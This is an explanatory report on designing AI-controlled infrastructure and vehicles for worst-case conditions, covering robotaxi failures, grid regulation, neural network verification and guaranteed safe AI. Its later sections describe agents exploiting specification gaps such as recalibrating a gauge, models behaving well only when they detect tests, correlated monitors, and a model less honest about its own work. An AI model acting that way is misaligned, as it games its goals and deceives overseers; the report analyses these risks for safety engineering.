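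California banned Waymo cars from freeways a day before the November storm, but the ban was unrelated to weather and separate from the pauses. Three cars had entered an active freeway construction zone, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it withdrew its cars from freeways in every city. In June it had recalled more than 3,800 cars because a software fault could lead them into closed construction zones. Freeway construction is routine, so these are failures in fairly typical conditions.

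### What regulators ask of robotaxi companies

After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that robotaxis would behave properly in an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think that companies should have to meet extra conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. The queue example above supports this view, because a support team that copes easily with 400 cars can fail completely with 1,600.

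San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has similarly asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans suited to their fleets and to test them in exercises with local agencies. It also wants data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo at first treated the number of times its cars stopped during the blackout as confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily. In its filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator needed to address in its new rules, because the company had already identified improvements.

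The company's fixes may well work in the next blackout, but that does not answer Koopman's question about earthquakes. A regulator could answer it by choosing a design event. For example, it might assume that half the traffic lights and all the mobile networks fail during the evening rush, and require a company to show that its cars would clear the main emergency routes within ten minutes. SFMTA proposes plans and exercises but does not specify how severe an emergency they must cover.

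California has focused on communication with emergency services. At the March hearing, a supervisor said that the law allows 30 seconds for a response, but the wait during the blackout was more than 50 minutes. A state law, AB 1777, also lets emergency officials send companies a geofence that their cars must avoid. From 2028 the state will fine companies whose robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech.

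These rules address real failures, but a geofence helps only if the cars can leave or avoid the area. During the blackout, dispatchers sent Waymo two messages to avoid the area around a fire. A car still blocked the street, and 21 minutes after the first message a dispatcher was on hold trying to get it moved. A car waiting for a remote assistant can't leave the area, however quickly the company receives the message.

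Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will supervise them more closely, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. A safety case could cover hazards that no regulator has listed, but as the Nimrod accident showed, it would need an inspector who can reject a bad argument.

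### Forecasts and advice in the control room

Grid operators let machine-learning software do much less on its own. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in use at the Texas grid operator. One forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will use, and the other detects unusual market prices. The paper lists software that recommends actions to operators during an emergency as a possible future use.

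Other companies have gone a little further. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes operators who use AI to monitor power lines and isolate faults. Dairyland Power, a cooperative, has built a private language model that inspectors can consult in the field through smart glasses. In most of these uses, a person still controls the equipment. Isolating a fault comes closer to closed-loop control, in which software measures the state of the grid and acts on it without human approval.

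Power grids have long used automatic relays, which follow fixed settings that engineers can inspect, though engineers sometimes get those settings wrong, as they did in Spain. A neural network's response to an unfamiliar voltage is much harder to predict. The next section describes methods for proving limits on such responses.

Stewart and colleagues recommend matching safeguards to the possible harm. An automatic energy report for a customer can go wrong without much damage, but software that disconnects equipment to protect the grid may need a conventional fallback and a way for people to take over. As in the San Francisco blackout, a human fallback helps only if enough people are free when many systems need them at once.

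A forecast can also do serious damage, even though it controls nothing directly. Suppose a model trained on mild winters predicts that demand rises by 500 MW for each degree of cold. Below −10°C, however, electric heaters switch on in many homes, and each further degree adds 1,500 MW. At −16°C the forecast is 6,000 MW too low. An operator who relied on it the day before would have started too few power stations, and the shortfall would exceed the reserves most grids hold for the loss of a single unit.

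The error could also leave neighbouring utilities short of power at the same time if they buy the same forecasting product. Stewart and colleagues report that smaller utilities often buy products with AI already built in, and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Data centres make demand harder to forecast because their power use depends on what their users and software are doing, as well as on the weather and the time of day.

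When AI only advises, an experienced operator might notice that its forecast looks too low for such a cold day. This advantage weakens as people come to trust the software and lose practice at forecasting without it. ERCOT currently reports the opposite problem, that power system experts can be reluctant to trust recommendations they cannot trace to a cause. Some of that reluctance seems healthy for conditions that were rare or absent in the training data.

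### Rules for AI on the grid

NERC's reliability standards generally regulate the result, whatever tools an operator uses. The 15-minute limit for recovering from a large loss, for example, is the same whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network produced the forecast. Such standards do not go out of date with each new product, but they allow an operator to adopt a learned tool without showing how it behaves in an extreme cold spell, provided the grid as a whole meets them. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expect rules to lag behind its adoption.

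The industry is trying to fill the gap itself. In August 2026, EPRI, the research institute that reviewed the Iberian blackout, announced a project called SAFERai.power (EPRI, 2026). It will produce a list of risk scenarios and ways AI systems can fail, templates for the evidence suppliers and users should provide, and an open-source tool for assessing each use of AI. The more than 25 founding members include NERC, several large grid operators, Microsoft and Nvidia.

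A shared method would help small utilities that cannot test products themselves. The evidence templates could also become the basis of a safety case. But the project is a voluntary collaboration, and some of its members sell AI products or the chips that run them. The project's value for adverse conditions will depend on whether the risk scenarios include severe ones, such as a cold spell outside the training data combined with a loss of communications.

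The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in road traffic management. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

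The definition may leave out some of the most important grid software. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A demand forecast may therefore fall outside the definition, even though a bad one could contribute to a blackout. The Act also doesn't specify what severity of conditions a robust system must withstand. Unless technical standards do, suppliers will have considerable freedom to choose.

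## Worst-case guarantees for learned controllers

A company that wants to show a neural network is safe usually begins with tests. Tests are good at finding common failures but much worse at showing that a failure is rare, especially in severe conditions, which seldom occur during testing.

### How little failure-free testing shows

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n failure-free trials, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n.

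Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying day and night.

Zero-failure testing works well for modest targets. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. Safety-critical software that acts only on demand typically has to handle a set number of random demands without failing, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would show a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

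Software that runs continuously is harder to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Correcting faults during testing doesn't help enough. As programmers removed six bugs from one experimental program, its failure probability per input fell to 0.0008. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because retraining one to correct a failure can change its response to other inputs.

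The 3/n bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a controller completes 3 million trials without failing, and 3,000 of them take place in severe storms. Its overall failure probability is at most about one in a million, but in a severe storm it could be as high as one in 1,000. If those 3,000 trials come from the same three storms, they are hardly independent, and even that bound is too optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives more cautious bounds for such cases.

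Engineers can learn more from each test by also analysing the program's code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with logical reasoning about the code to calculate a range for the failure rate at a stated confidence level. A regulator with a numerical limit needs to know this rate, because a single bad input shows only that the program can fail. Researchers have developed separate proof methods for neural networks.

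### Proving limits on a network's output

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier is software that tries to prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. This set corresponds to the uncertainty set in robust optimisation.

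The basic technique, bound propagation, calculates the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(2x − 3y + 1), where x and y lie between 0 and 1. The sum inside is smallest when x = 0 and y = 1, which gives −2, and largest when x = 1 and y = 0, which gives 3. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the output lies between 0 and 3. The verifier repeats this layer by layer, using only simple arithmetic, to get a range for the network's output that holds for every input within the starting ranges.

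The ranges become too wide when units share an input. For example, in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so simple intervals give a total between 0 and 2. But x and −x cannot both be positive, so the true range is 0 to 1. With a safety limit of 1.5, the verifier would fail to prove the network safe, even though its output never exceeds 1.

Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. The output range is 0 to 1 on both halves, which is exact.

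Before they split anything, the best verifiers try a cheaper improvement, which is to track straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then for any α between 0 and 1

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, the upper lines for the two terms are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the verifier finds the correct upper limit without splitting. The lower limit depends on the slope α chosen for each term. Using the same α for both terms gives 0, which is correct, but using 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives −1. α,β-CROWN, a leading tool, adjusts these slopes automatically.

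If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Each unit whose input may be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units give about 10^15. The verifier avoids checking most of them individually by discarding each group as soon as the group's bounds prove it safe, a strategy called branch and bound. It stops early if it finds an input that breaks the limit.

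### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track in July 2026. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. This 94% success rate does not show that the field has nearly finished its work, because the competitors vote on which sets of problems to include, the average time limit is under two and a half minutes, and a deliberately simple tool solved 46% of the problems.

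One benchmark set in the neural network verification competition shows progress. It contains 45 small networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks in 2017, a single property could take days, and some checks never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each property. It also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the problems for that network allow only one pixel to change.

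The sets of inputs often span only tiny physical changes. In one group of problems, an indoor robot must still recognise an object after its camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classifies 84% of the unaltered photographs correctly. If every colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, α,β-CROWN can prove that 66% of the photographs stay correctly classified under any such change, and it runs out of time on another 7%. A similar network classifies 57% correctly, and 35% are proven to stay correct for changes of up to 8.

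Nobody knows how to express "every view of a flooded road" as limits on pixel values, so some researchers use a second network that generates images from a few numbers. In one set of problems, a camera guides an aircraft along a taxiway, and the verifier treats the image generator and the controller as one network. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof then covers a range of physical situations, but only for the images the generator produces, and a generator trained on dry taxiways can't be relied on to produce realistic images of a flooded one.

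Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. The runner-up solved 3,108 problems and has no incorrect results on the list. A two-person team had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. In the long run, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check, which would matter more than who or what wrote the tool.

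### Neural networks for optimal power flow

Grid operators use a calculation called optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping generators, lines and voltages within their limits. The equations for alternating current are nonlinear and slow to solve. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the solution for four test grids. The grids had 57 to 793 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

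Of the two neural network designs compared, the "power" network predicts the generators' settings, and an ordinary solver then calculates the flows and voltages. This is 40 to 140 times as fast as the full optimisation. The "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus directly, which makes it thousands of times as fast as the full optimisation, and up to 60,397 times as fast on the largest grid.

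For each grid, Giraud and colleagues generated 55,000 demand patterns, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and set 5,000 aside for testing. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find a ceiling on the largest violation that any pattern in that range could cause. Their program starts with a trial ceiling, lowers it when the verifier proves that it holds, and raises it when the proof fails or runs out of time.

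The table shows the largest amount by which the power network violates a generator's active power limit. One unit usually equals 100 MW in such test grids.

| Buses | Largest in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

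On the largest grid, which has a nominal demand of 13,218 MW, 5,000 tests found no violation, but the verifier could not rule out one of nearly 3,900 MW. The true worst case lies somewhere between zero and that upper bound, so the results neither exclude a large violation nor prove that one can happen. For the voltage network on the same grid, the upper bound was 3,820 units, or about 29 times the entire demand. That figure mostly reflects loose bounds and a five-minute time limit rather than the network itself.

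Giraud and colleagues lowered the ceilings by changing the penalty used in training. An ordinary penalty discourages violations at the training examples, while theirs applies to an upper bound on the violation over the whole range of demand, computed at each step by a quick form of bound propagation. The ceilings in the table fell by 44 to 89%. (The paper's text gives the reduction as at least 55%, but its figures for the 57-bus and 300-bus grids are lower.) For the voltage network on the largest grid, the ceiling fell from 3,820 to 4.66, but the largest violation in the tests hardly changed, going from 0.75 to 0.76. Much of the drop in the ceiling probably came from making the network easier to analyse.

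The power network lost no measurable cost efficiency. The voltage network's score for cost optimality fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-bus grid. It rose on the largest grid, but there the match between predicted and actual active demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and training took 42% longer.

The penalty also averages the violations over all components, so the average can stay low even when one generator has a large violation. On the 118-bus grid, the voltage network's ceilings fell below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but one generator still had a ceiling of nearly 11%.

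These methods are not ready for use in a control room. On the largest grid, the voltage network could still put a voltage outside its limits by up to 35% of the normal value. Operators cannot simply cap a voltage as they can a generator's output, because voltage depends on everything else on the grid. The guarantee also covers demand only up to 100% of nominal and assumes that every line is in service, so it does not cover a record cold evening with a line out.

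### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is an older and cheaper way to prepare a network for the worst case. It uses the most harmful input that a search can find, without proving that nothing worse exists. For an image classifier with weights θ, the problem is to

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The formula is minimax for each image, but E averages over the images, so a network can score well while failing completely on a few of them.

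The computer calculates how each pixel affects the error, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, cuts any change larger than ε back to that limit, and repeats. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses ten pixel-changing steps during training and sets ε to 8/255. Training for too long can lower accuracy on attacked test images, which may peak early.

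Progress was rapid at first but has since slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% in the first influential work, by Madry and colleagues, to 71% in 2023. In April 2026 the top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench was still a network from 2024, with 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on unaltered images.

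Bartoldson's *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* introduced the network that set that record. It predicts that larger networks and more data will bring slow gains up to a plateau near 90%. People seem to reach about the same limit, and part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

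A network's score under attack can overstate its robustness if the attack is too weak. The second-place network on RobustBench scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, but a different attack reduced this to 73.1%. For a different network, α,β-CROWN could prove an accuracy of 35% at the same limit, which gives a rough idea of the gap between resisting known attacks and having a guarantee.

Robustness to attack also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Where figures were available for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the task. That is a large loss for a camera that rarely or never receives images altered by an attacker.

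A network that resists one kind of change may not resist another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points, averaged over ten networks, between different ways of measuring the size of a change. Rain on a lens differs even more from the small pixel changes in these tests.

### Learning to act under the worst model

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as it can over time. The Bellman equation defines the value V of being in state s:

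V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The controller receives a reward r for action a, and P is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Since the real world may differ from the simulator, robust reinforcement learning replaces P with a set 𝒫 of possible models and assumes the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫 of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

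Suppose a pump earns 6 an hour at low speed, where it never breaks, and 10 an hour at high speed, where it has a 5% chance each hour of breaking permanently. With γ = 0.9, low speed is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 and high speed is worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 69, so high speed is better under the ordinary equation. If the chance of breaking could be anything up to 10%, high speed is worth only 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 53 in the worst case, so low speed is better under the robust equation.

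Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published versions of the robust equation in 2005. A computer can solve the equation exactly if it can list every state and the set of models is simple enough. The usual version lets the worst model differ from state to state, which assumes the worst case can occur in every state at once, so it can be as overcautious as Soyster's method for wind farms.

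A robot or a car has far too many states to list, so engineers approximate V with a neural network and lose the guarantee. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues trained simulated walking robots against a second network, which learned to push them at the worst moments. These robots coped better with unfamiliar weights and friction than ordinarily trained ones did, but such test results don't guarantee performance in untested conditions.

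### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers do not have to prove anything about a learned controller if they can override it in time. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple, verified one when the system nears the edge of a safe set. The safe set contains the states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm.

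For example, a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs 40 m to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. In that time the learned controller could cover another 2 m and speed up slightly, so the monitor must switch to the backup controller once the obstacle is about 43 m away. At greater distances, the learned controller may take any action.

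The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the car's braking. If water on the road halves the braking force, the car needs 80 m to stop and a switch at 43 m comes too late. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would be safe in both cases, but it would interrupt the learned controller far more often on dry days.

Simplex also needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, though a stopped Waymo can block an ambulance. An aircraft must keep flying, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

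A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and require the controller to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge, where h is zero, it cannot go any further. At each moment a filter takes the learned controller's action and changes it as little as possible to meet this condition.

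Suppose the water in a storage basin must stay below 5 m. Inflow raises it by 0.4 m an hour, and pumps can lower it by up to 0.6 m an hour. With h equal to 5 minus the level, and α equal to 0.5 per hour, the filter enforces these minimum pumping rates:

| Water level | Lowest pumping rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 4.0 m | None |
| 4.5 m | 0.15 m an hour |
| 4.8 m | 0.30 m an hour |
| 5.0 m | 0.40 m an hour |

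If a cloudburst doubles the inflow to 0.8 m an hour, the pumps are too weak to meet the condition above 4.6 m, and the guarantee fails however good the filter is. Engineers therefore have to decide the worst inflow to design for before they choose h, just as a dike designer has to decide which flood the dike should withstand.

A suitable h is hard to find by hand for complicated systems, so researchers also train neural networks to represent it and then verify the networks. The proof must cover the whole state space, not just small changes around known examples. The 2026 verification competition included such problems for control tasks with two to six state variables. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with ten values per variable has a million points for six variables and 10^20 for twenty.

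### What each method requires

| Method | What engineers must supply | Largest examples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | Independent trials in realistic conditions | Any system they can run often enough | Statistical, for the conditions tested |
| Verification | The network, an exact specification and a bounded set of inputs | 793-bus grid; attempts on a network with 138 million parameters | Proof, within the set |
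| Adversarial training | A limit on changes to the input | Large image classifiers | None |
| Robust reinforcement learning | A reward and a set of possible models | Simulated robots, without a guarantee | Only for simple enough problems |
| Run-time switching | A model, a safe set and a safe fallback | Fighter aircraft | As good as the model |
| Barrier functions | A model, a safe set and strong enough controls | Six state variables, for learned functions in the 2026 competition | As good as the model |

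Engineers can combine these methods. With run-time protection, a small verified program, the monitor, can guard a network far too large to verify. But the monitor needs accurate data on the system's state. If it relies on the same camera or water gauge as the network, one faulty sensor can make both fail, a common-cause failure like the one that disabled the emergency systems at Browns Ferry. A separate gauge for the monitor may therefore improve safety more than a tighter proof about the network.

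## Whether worst-case design carries over to AI-controlled systems

Worst-case design works for dikes and power grids because five conditions roughly hold. Engineers can estimate the limits of what the system will face. They have a model that predicts how it will behave within those limits. The system's parts fail independently, or engineers know how the failures are linked. The system changes little between reviews. If something goes wrong, it has a safe state to fall back to, such as shutdown for a reactor.

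These conditions don't hold perfectly even in infrastructure. Dutch river dikes were weaker than the models predicted, and Spanish solar plants disconnected together. If engineers know roughly how far one condition is from holding, they can compensate with a safety margin. With learned systems, several conditions can fail at once, and often nobody knows by how much.

The table applies the conditions to three systems: a neural network that controls one device, a fleet of driverless cars and a general-purpose AI agent. Such an agent is typically a language model that can browse the web, run programs and use other tools to complete a task.

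| Condition | One device | Vehicle fleet | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions have limits | Usually holds | Weaker for people and city-wide events | Fails, though developers can limit permissions |
| A model predicts behaviour | Holds where the physics is simple | Weaker where people are involved | Fails for open-ended tasks |
| Failures are independent or understood | Holds unless many devices share software | Fails if planners treat the cars as separate | Fails for copies of one model |
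| The system stays the same | Holds if the owner freezes the software | Weaker with every update | Fails, because the model, tools and web pages all change |
| A safe state exists | Depends on the device | A stopped car can block the road | Pausing cannot undo past actions |

### Limits and predictions

Worst-case design is easy to apply to a learned pump controller. The controller's inputs might be a water level, an inflow and a motor temperature, each with a physical range, and engineers can predict the effect of each pumping rate with simple equations. They still have to choose the largest inflow to design for, but a verifier can then check every combination of inputs within the limits.

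People may change their behaviour in response to automated cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of automated cars that drive a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infers that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the limit is three.) But the inference may no longer hold if human drivers get used to the cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

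Engineers can instead list everything a person might do and require the car to be safe in every case, but this can make the car very slow. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian could step out from behind a parked van 3 m ahead. Even if the car reacts instantly, it can stop in time only if it is travelling at no more than √(2 × 5 × 3), or 5.5 metres per second (about 20 km/h). It could drive faster if the engineers assumed that pedestrians always look first, but the safety guarantee would then not cover pedestrians who don't.

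An agent's inputs include the text of any web page it opens, and its actions can affect software, companies and people. Nobody can list every possible input or model every effect. Limiting the agent's permissions is easier. An agent that can read a grid's measurements but has no connection to its switches cannot open a circuit breaker, whatever it reads. It can still give an operator bad advice, which the operator may follow.

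Small modelling errors also add up over long tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that relies on it holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

### Identical copies share every flaw

Cars in a fleet with the same software and sensors will usually all make the same mistake in the same floodwater, whereas human drivers may judge it differently.

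Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, one car fails per storm on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is about one in nine million. Now suppose the cars can fail only through a flaw in their shared software, and each storm has a 0.1% chance of triggering it in all of them at once. The average is still one failure per storm, but in about one storm in 1,000, all 1,000 cars fail.

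Shared software can also leave a grid with too little reserve. In a hypothetical case, 500 battery sites of 10 MW each run the same learned controller. An operator who lists each site as a separate contingency plans for a loss of 10 MW, but an unusual voltage pattern could make every controller disconnect its site, and the grid would lose 5,000 MW. The continental European grid holds enough fast reserve to cover a loss of 3,000 MW. Operators could treat each software version as a single component in the N-1 check and cap the capacity that depends on it.

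Buying software from several suppliers may help less than it seems. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, and networks trained on similar data may also share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses also matter when one model monitors another. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that several different models could look for malicious inputs, but their failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. A monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches is unlikely to fail independently of that agent.

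One advantage of using identical software is that engineers can correct it in every car after one makes a mistake, whereas human drivers mostly have to learn for themselves. Companies can also release an update to a small part of the fleet first, which limits the damage from flaws that show up in ordinary driving. But a trial in dry weather will not reveal a flaw that only a flood triggers.

### Software updates can void earlier evidence

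A dike changes little between inspections, while a car company may change its software several times a year or more. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day. By the 3/n rule, they need 30 days without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one per million miles. If the company updates the software every two weeks, each version drives only 1.4 million miles. Even with no failures, that shows only that the rate is below about one per 470,000 miles.

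Results from older versions are still some evidence about a new one, especially if the update is small. But to rely on them, the company has to show that the change did no harm elsewhere, which is difficult after retraining a neural network.

A new version can also be worse than the old one. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which is how well a model keeps to what people want. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. The predecessor's results would therefore have been a poor guide to the new model, but OpenAI found the problem by testing again.

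Proofs can keep up with updates if they are quick to repeat. A verifier that takes a few minutes can check every new version of a small network before release, much as grid operators repeat the N-1 check every 15 minutes. Users also have to know that the proof applies to the version that is running. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme she directs, lists this among the problems that need more work before organisations can rely on each other's proofs.

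### When stopping is not safe

If a pump's learned controller fails, a simple switch can run the pump at a fixed speed. A self-driving car can stop, but it may then block the road, as happened during the San Francisco blackout.

Whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. A developer can pause a training run and lose only time and money, but an agent that stops halfway through a switching sequence on a grid may leave the grid in a worse state than if it had finished. Stopping also does not recall an email the agent has sent or a file it has published. Designers can reduce this problem by having the agent prepare all its changes in advance and apply them together after a check, so that nothing has changed if it stops before the check.

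### An optimiser may find the gaps

A storm's path does not depend on where the dikes are weak, but an AI agent selects actions that score well against its goal. The agent may exploit a badly written rule if that scores better than acting honestly, even if its training never rewarded harm itself.

Suppose one plan in a million satisfies the written specification but does something its authors would have forbidden. An optimiser that compares ten million random plans has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one such plan, and will choose it if it scores best. A return period is of little use here, because the probability of failure depends on how thoroughly the system searches.

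This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. For example, an agent told to keep the reading on a water gauge below 5 m at the lowest cost might recalibrate the gauge because that costs less than running the pumps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have reported cases of AI systems acting in ways their developers did not intend, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

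A narrow controller does most of its searching during training. Engineers can then freeze it and examine what training produced. A general-purpose agent also searches for plans while it works, on tasks its developers may never have seen.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. An agent told to keep the water below 5 m has nothing more to gain once the level is 4 m, whereas one told to keep it as low as possible is always rewarded for reducing it further, by whatever means. A target that can be fully met reduces the incentive to exploit gaps in the specification but does not remove the gaps, since recalibrating the gauge could still be the easiest way to meet the 5 m target.

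Tests are also less informative for a system that can recognise them. Inspecting a dike does not change its strength, but a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this hard to rule out by testing alone.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to prove that their systems do. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

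The verifiers described earlier can prove that a network's steering angle stays within limits, but they need a world model to prove that the car stays on the road.

The proposal ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Automated attempts to make the system fail reach level 4 or 5. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where engineers can calculate how much of the system they have not yet covered. The proposal ranks world models on a separate scale, with a trained simulator that nobody can interpret at level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited at level 3.

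The approach is most practical when the verifier checks an AI's plan instead of the AI itself. The plan can then be checked even if the AI is too large and complicated for anyone to understand. For example, a grid operator could let an AI propose which power stations to turn up or down, and carry out the plan only if it passes the ordinary N-1 check. Operators already have much of the world model and specification for this, though both may still be incomplete, as the unmodelled relays in Spanish power plants showed.

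For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the car is still within its operational design domain. If the assumptions that define this domain are about to fail, a backup system takes over, which has fewer rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The main controller would not have to handle a city-wide blackout, but the monitor would have to detect one and the backup would have to get the car off the road.

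Some proponents of formal proof for AI compare AI with bridges. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding how a system works, but a weaker one for formal proof. Bridge builders also gained better steel and more experience, and they still use safety margins because their models are imperfect.

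### Whether anyone can write the models and specifications

Critics doubt that people can write an adequate world model or specification for a general-purpose agent. To prove that an agent will never help someone make a poison, the world model would have to predict which molecules harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone is not enough to predict this, because it also depends on facts about human cells. The specification would have to define harm, but people disagree about whether, for example, blunt medical advice is harmful. A capable agent may also find any small error in the definition.

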